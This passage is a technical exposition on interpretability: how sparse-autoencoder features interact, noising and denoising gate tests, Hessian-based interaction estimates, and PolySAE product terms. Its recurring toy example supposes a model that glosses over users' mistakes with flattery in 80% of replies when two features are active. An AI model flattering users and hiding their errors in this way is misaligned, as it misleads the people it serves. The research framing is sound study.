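An attribution graph can also show an interaction that the network doesn't have. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) studies a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. When 5% of the training examples were the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned a feature for that combination. A graph for this example would show the three numbers being combined, which the network never does. Olah presents this as a preliminary result. In this toy case, the extra feature disappeared when training also required the transcoder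 to respond to small input changes as the original network does.

### Finding gates with two kinds of patching

Comparing patching in both directions is another way to look for interactions. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* sorts the inputs to a component into AND, OR and ADDER gates, which correspond to conjunction, redundancy and addition.

*Noising* starts with a normal run and replaces one connection's activation with the one from an altered prompt. *Denoising* starts with the altered prompt and restores one normal activation. In the ideal case, the two tests give different results for each gate:

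| Gate | Does noising one input have an effect? | Does denoising one input have an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| AND | yes | no |
| OR | no | yes |
| ADDER | yes | yes |

The researchers applied this method to GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They checked the AND, OR and ADDER labels by removing one or two inputs to the same component. Removing one input to an OR gate did little damage, and removing a second input to an AND gate did little further damage. For ADDER gates, removing two inputs did much more damage than removing one. AND gates usually joined parts of the model with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined parts with the same function, as we would expect of backups. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

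This method takes little compute because it doesn't require testing every pair to find candidates. But it applies to connections between attention heads and MLP layers, not features, and each connection must be either included or excluded. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, some additive connections will look like AND gates, so the researchers kept similar numbers in both. Some search methods also keep one input of an OR gate during noising, so that input appears in both sets and looks like part of an ADDER. The proportions of the three gates varied with the search method, so they are not a reliable estimate of how common interactions are. The three labels also leave out cases where one input reverses the effect of another.

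### Why scores for single edges miss interactions

Many methods save time by using a gradient to estimate the importance of each edge. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, show what this leaves out. Suppose that two edges change the input of the same component by Δ₁ and Δ₂. If the output score varies smoothly and the changes are small, their interaction is approximately

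I ≈ Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the score with respect to the component's input. It describes how the effect of changing one part of the input varies as another part changes. A gradient contains only first derivatives, so adding up gradient-based scores always predicts an interaction of zero.

For example, if the score is u² and u starts at 3, changes of +1 and +2 to u separately raise the score by 7 and 16. Together they raise it by 27, which is 4 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is 4. The second derivative is 2, so the formula also gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Halving both changes roughly halves the separate effects, to 3.25 and 7, but cuts the interaction to a quarter, from 4 to 1. This fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that effects were usually closer to additive when they removed only half of each feature's contribution.

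The formula can fail when there is a threshold. The target in the earlier example receives +6 from each of two features and has a threshold of 8. With both features on, its input is 12 and small changes have additive effects, so the second derivatives are zero and the formula predicts no interaction. However, removing either feature lowers the input to 6, which turns the target off. Tan and colleagues note that their proof doesn't apply at such thresholds, but that comparing the four conditions directly still works.

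Ignoring interactions may not matter much if the aim is only to find the relevant edges. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network to identify known circuits in small, partly artificial transformers. Its median AUROC was 0.946 when it could pass information between related edges and 0.926 when it couldn't, and this small improvement may have causes other than the sharing of information.

### From a graph to a claim of interaction

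In the attribution graph for Haiku's completion of "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both pathways lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested these pathways by intervening on the features. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, while inhibiting "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones produced "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that both pathways affect the answer.

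The attribution graph doesn't show whether "say Austin" needs both the "Texas" and "say a capital" inputs or adds their effects. Either could explain why "Austin" stops being the top answer when one input is missing. To tell which is right, a researcher would have to inhibit the "Texas" features alone, the "say a capital" features alone, and both together, then compare the results with a run where nothing is inhibited. The researcher should measure the activity of "say Austin" as well as the score for "Austin", because the interaction might occur before or after that feature. The study of secrecy features by Lim and colleagues lacked this comparison.

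The test should use the original model, with the same strengths and layers in every condition. Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the layer range that gave the largest effect, which is reasonable for finding a mechanism but could bias an estimate of an interaction. It would also help to run the test both with attention frozen and with it free. If the interaction appears only when attention is free, it probably depends on a change in what the model attends to.

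Some graphs need further tests. If one feature might act through another, the researcher has to hold the second fixed while changing the first. If the suspected partner feature is inactive, the researcher has to find a prompt that activates it or add it by steering. If a cross-layer graph shows a direct step from early features to the output, the researcher can block the information passing between the layers in the original model. If the behaviour then fails, the graph has probably skipped a step, and the interaction may be in that step.

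## Would a better set of features remove the interactions?

Whether two features interact depends partly on which features the researcher starts with. Suppose an SAE has one feature for a flattering tone and another for the user being wrong. The model glosses over mistakes in 80% of its replies when both are active, and never otherwise. The interaction is 80 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 80 percentage points. Now suppose a second SAE, trained on the same layer, has a single feature for flattering someone who is wrong. Turning it on raises the rate from 0% to 80%. The model is the same, but its behaviour now counts as a single-feature effect instead of an interaction.

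The second SAE still has to combine the two conditions, and it does so in its encoder, the part that calculates how active each feature is. If t is 1 when the tone is flattering and w is 1 when the user is wrong, the encoder can calculate the combined feature as max(0, t + w − 1). If a developer makes the model's tone more flattering, the result will still depend on whether the user is wrong.

The evidence so far suggests that a better set of features would remove some interactions but not all of them. Interactions that come from badly chosen features should shrink as dictionaries improve, but those that come from computation in later layers would remain however the features were relabelled.

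### The cost of a feature for every combination

A dictionary of m features has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. With 16,384 features, a common SAE size, that makes about 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. Most won't matter for any behaviour, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

Each combination is also rare. If two unrelated features are each active on one token in 1,000, both are active on one token in a million. A training set of 500 million tokens would contain about 500 examples of the pair, and probably at most one of a given triple of such features. That is very little text for learning a feature or labelling it.

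SAEs already learn some conjunctions. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" feature that replaces separate features for "red" and "triangle". One active feature can reconstruct the input as well as two, so the sparsity penalty favours the combined feature. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this happens when the two concepts often occur together. Concepts that often occur together are not necessarily the ones that jointly affect behaviour, so these conjunctions may remove few interactions.

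Some features that large SAEs learn seem to be composite. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a second SAE trained on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions using only 2,304 simpler ones, with about four combined for each feature.

The alternative is to keep the parts separate and let the model combine them. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found groups of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B for ten countries and three relations (capital, currency and language). These thirteen groups cover all 30 combinations of country and relation. On a prompt about China's capital, they suppressed the groups for China and capitals and amplified those for Nigeria and languages, and the model answered "English". Double swaps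 like this produced the intended answer in 90% of cases for country facts, 64% for translating words and 19% for transforming verbs, such as into the past tense. Swapping only the relation worked in 23% of the verb cases, so most of those failures probably don't come from combining two changes.

### Interactions that come from poor features

A poor dictionary can create an interaction where a better one would have none. Suppose that flattery depends only on how deferential the model is:

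flattery = max(0, deference − 1)

The SAE has mixed deference with style, with one feature for formal deference and another for casual deference. Each adds 1 unit of deference. Steering either one alone produces no flattery, while steering both produces 1 unit of flattery, so the interaction is 1. Separate features for deference and formality would not interact, because formality has no effect on flattery. The threshold would show up as a bend in how flattery responds to deference alone.

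Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a reason to expect such mixtures to disappear as SAEs grow. They assume that a model forms each representation by adding up a few "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data and the sparsity setting, SAEs recover the most common atoms first and recover more atoms as they grow. Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person also needs the word "nosidewalk". The words "tree" and "sidewalk" cover the same situations with shorter descriptions.

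They tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. This is good evidence that many features reappear when a different SAE is used. It isn't direct evidence about behaviour, because an embedding model doesn't write replies.

However, a dictionary with more atomic features can still have more interactions. Researchers who try to make features more atomic are trying to get rid of conjunctions. *C2R* (2026), for example, describes a change to SAE training that reduces the overlap between features, including in an 8-billion-parameter model. An atomic dictionary would remove the false interaction between formal and casual deference, but it would also bring back the 80-point interaction between a flattering tone and the user being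 wrong.

### Interactions that come from later layers

New features can sometimes hide an interaction even when a later layer really does combine two signals. Suppose that a behaviour score is t × w, so it needs both. Define two new features, p = (t + w)/2 and q = (t − w)/2. Then

t × w = p² − q²

Here p and q contribute separate terms, so they don't interact. But suppose a second behaviour depends on t². In the new features, t² = p² + 2pq + q², and the 2pq term is a new interaction. No choice of two directions removes the interaction from both behaviours. Since the same dictionary has to describe all of a model's behaviours, some interactions will usually remain. The new features are also hard to label, because q is half the amount by which flattering tone exceeds wrongness.

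Networks can also combine features using far fewer neurons than the entries a dictionary would need to list the combinations. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that is more efficient than using a separate neuron for each pair of features. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and responds when at least two are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair shows whether both are active. Other features add noise, but not much if few are active at once. The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of features, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

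These proofs apply to very large networks and to features that are either on or off. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the conjunction of every pair of features readable. An SAE or a probe could therefore find a conjunction that the model never uses, and steering it might do nothing.

Ma and colleagues found that features were more additive in later layers, which is evidence for both views. Random mixtures of the features also became more additive in eight of nine comparisons, so part of the improvement must come from having less computation left, whatever the features are. But SAE features were more additive than the mixtures in all 33 comparisons across models, tasks and layers, so the choice of features matters too.

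Context can also change which features are active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Across 200 sequences with up to five adjectives, the added words typically switched off 20 to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun. If features simply accumulated, "yellow" would add some and leave the ones for "shovel" active.

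One possible cause of the lost features is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one. Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar losses of features in SAEs designed to reduce absorption, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the middle layers of their main model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used some of them. The study measured which features were active, not what they did. Still, a researcher who ablates "user is wrong" in a flattering context might find no effect because the feature is already off.

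### Adding products of features to the decoder

Instead of learning a feature for each conjunction, an SAE can learn what happens when its existing features are active together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder and add products to the decoder:

x ≈ b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

Each z is the activity of one feature. The letters a, b (with subscripts) and c stand for the directions of single features, pairs and triples, respectively. The constants λ₂ and λ₃ set the weight of the pairs and triples. If both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE. When a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature are both active, the product term can add a direction for Starbucks, which neither feature has alone.

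There are 134 million pairs, far too many to train a separate direction for each. PolySAE instead compresses the feature activities into a short list of numbers (64 for GPT-2 small), squares and cubes them, and converts the results back into directions. Squaring uᵢzᵢ + uⱼzⱼ produces the term 2uᵢuⱼzᵢzⱼ, so the squares supply all the pairwise products. This adds only about 3% to the GPT-2 SAE's parameter count.

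The researchers tested the features by using only the most informative one to classify texts by properties such as topic, sentiment and language. The table gives the average F1, a measure of classification accuracy, over six tasks and three types of SAE.

| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
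| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The average gain is about 8 points, but it shrinks as models get larger, and nobody has tested a model above 2 billion parameters. The products also didn't improve reconstruction. The error was lower than an ordinary SAE's in three of the 12 comparisons and higher in seven. If missing products were a major reason SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, we would expect a clearer improvement.

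Koromilas and colleagues then asked whether the product terms just record which features often occur together. For each pair, they measured the strength of the learned interaction as the length of its direction, and counted how often both features were active in a million texts. The correlation between strength and count was 0.06. For comparison, in an ordinary SAE, the covariance between feature activities had a correlation of 0.82 with the same kind of count.

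The 0.06 correlation is good evidence that the product terms aren't just a list of frequent pairs. It doesn't show that they are meaningful, since random strengths would also have a correlation near zero. The 0.82 is a weak baseline, because covariance is itself calculated from joint activity. More direct evidence comes from an AI judge that rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs and found 12% to be highly interpretable combinations. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the judge would say the same of random pairs.

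The researchers also steered GPT-2 small with 27 combinations of features on 324 prompts. For example, steering with "Canada" and "oil" made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline. The intended word moved up the model's ranking of next words in 71% of cases and down in only three cases. However, the researchers steered by adding the two features' ordinary directions, without the product term, so the test doesn't measure an interaction. It does suggest that PolySAE learns better single features.

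### Overlapping directions that never meet

Interactions may also come from overlap between feature directions. Overlap affects a reconstruction only when both features are active, so Costa and Tolooshams measure "effective interference", which combines cosine similarity with joint activity.

For example, suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and are active together on 1% of tokens, each with activity 2 on those tokens. Their effective interference is 0.5 × 0.01 × (2 × 2) = 0.02. A pair with a similarity of only 0.1 has the same effective interference if its features are active together on 5% of tokens, again with activity 2.

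In SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, total overlap between directions rose during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. The SAEs mainly separated the features that were active together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE designed to allow closely aligned features as long as they aren't active on the same input. A researcher who looked only at cosine similarity would overestimate the interference in such an SAE.

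### Interactions in activations and in behaviour

Effective interference is a term in the squared length of the reconstruction. If the two features in the first example are both active, each contributes 4 to the squared length, and their overlap adds another 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 4, for a total of 12. The squared length therefore has an interaction of 4, even though the reconstruction is an exact sum of the two features. The behaviour might have no interaction or a much larger one, depending on what later layers do with the sum.

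A product term in PolySAE describes how features combine in the activation, while an interaction in behaviour comes from what happens after the researcher's intervention. If the activation contains a separate direction for Starbucks, earlier layers have probably already combined the star and the coffee. Later layers might not use that direction, in which case the product term improves the reconstruction but doesn't affect the output. Or the activation might be a perfect sum of "flattering tone" and "user is wrong", with no product to find, and a rectifier five layers later might activate only when both are present.

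Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same point in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. They measured how often predictions based on the features' separate effects were wrong about whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the behaviour score. Reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with the frequency of these mistakes (correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 on three tasks), so a developer can't assume that the effects of features add up best in the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error.

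### How to tell the two sources apart

If poor features cause an interaction, it should shrink when researchers switch to a better dictionary at the same layer, with the same model and prompts. This should happen across many behaviours, and not because the new dictionary stores conjunctions as features. If later computation causes the interaction, it should persist after the switch but disappear when researchers replace the responsible layer with a linear approximation, whichever dictionary they use.

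The flattery example suggests a more specific test. Researchers can take the direction of the feature for flattering someone who is wrong and remove its components along the "flattering tone" and "user is wrong" directions. If steering with the remainder still makes the model gloss over mistakes, and steering with random directions of the same length does not, the model probably combined the two signals before this layer, and the combination should have its own feature. If the effect disappears, the combined feature was probably just the sum of the other two, and later layers combine them.
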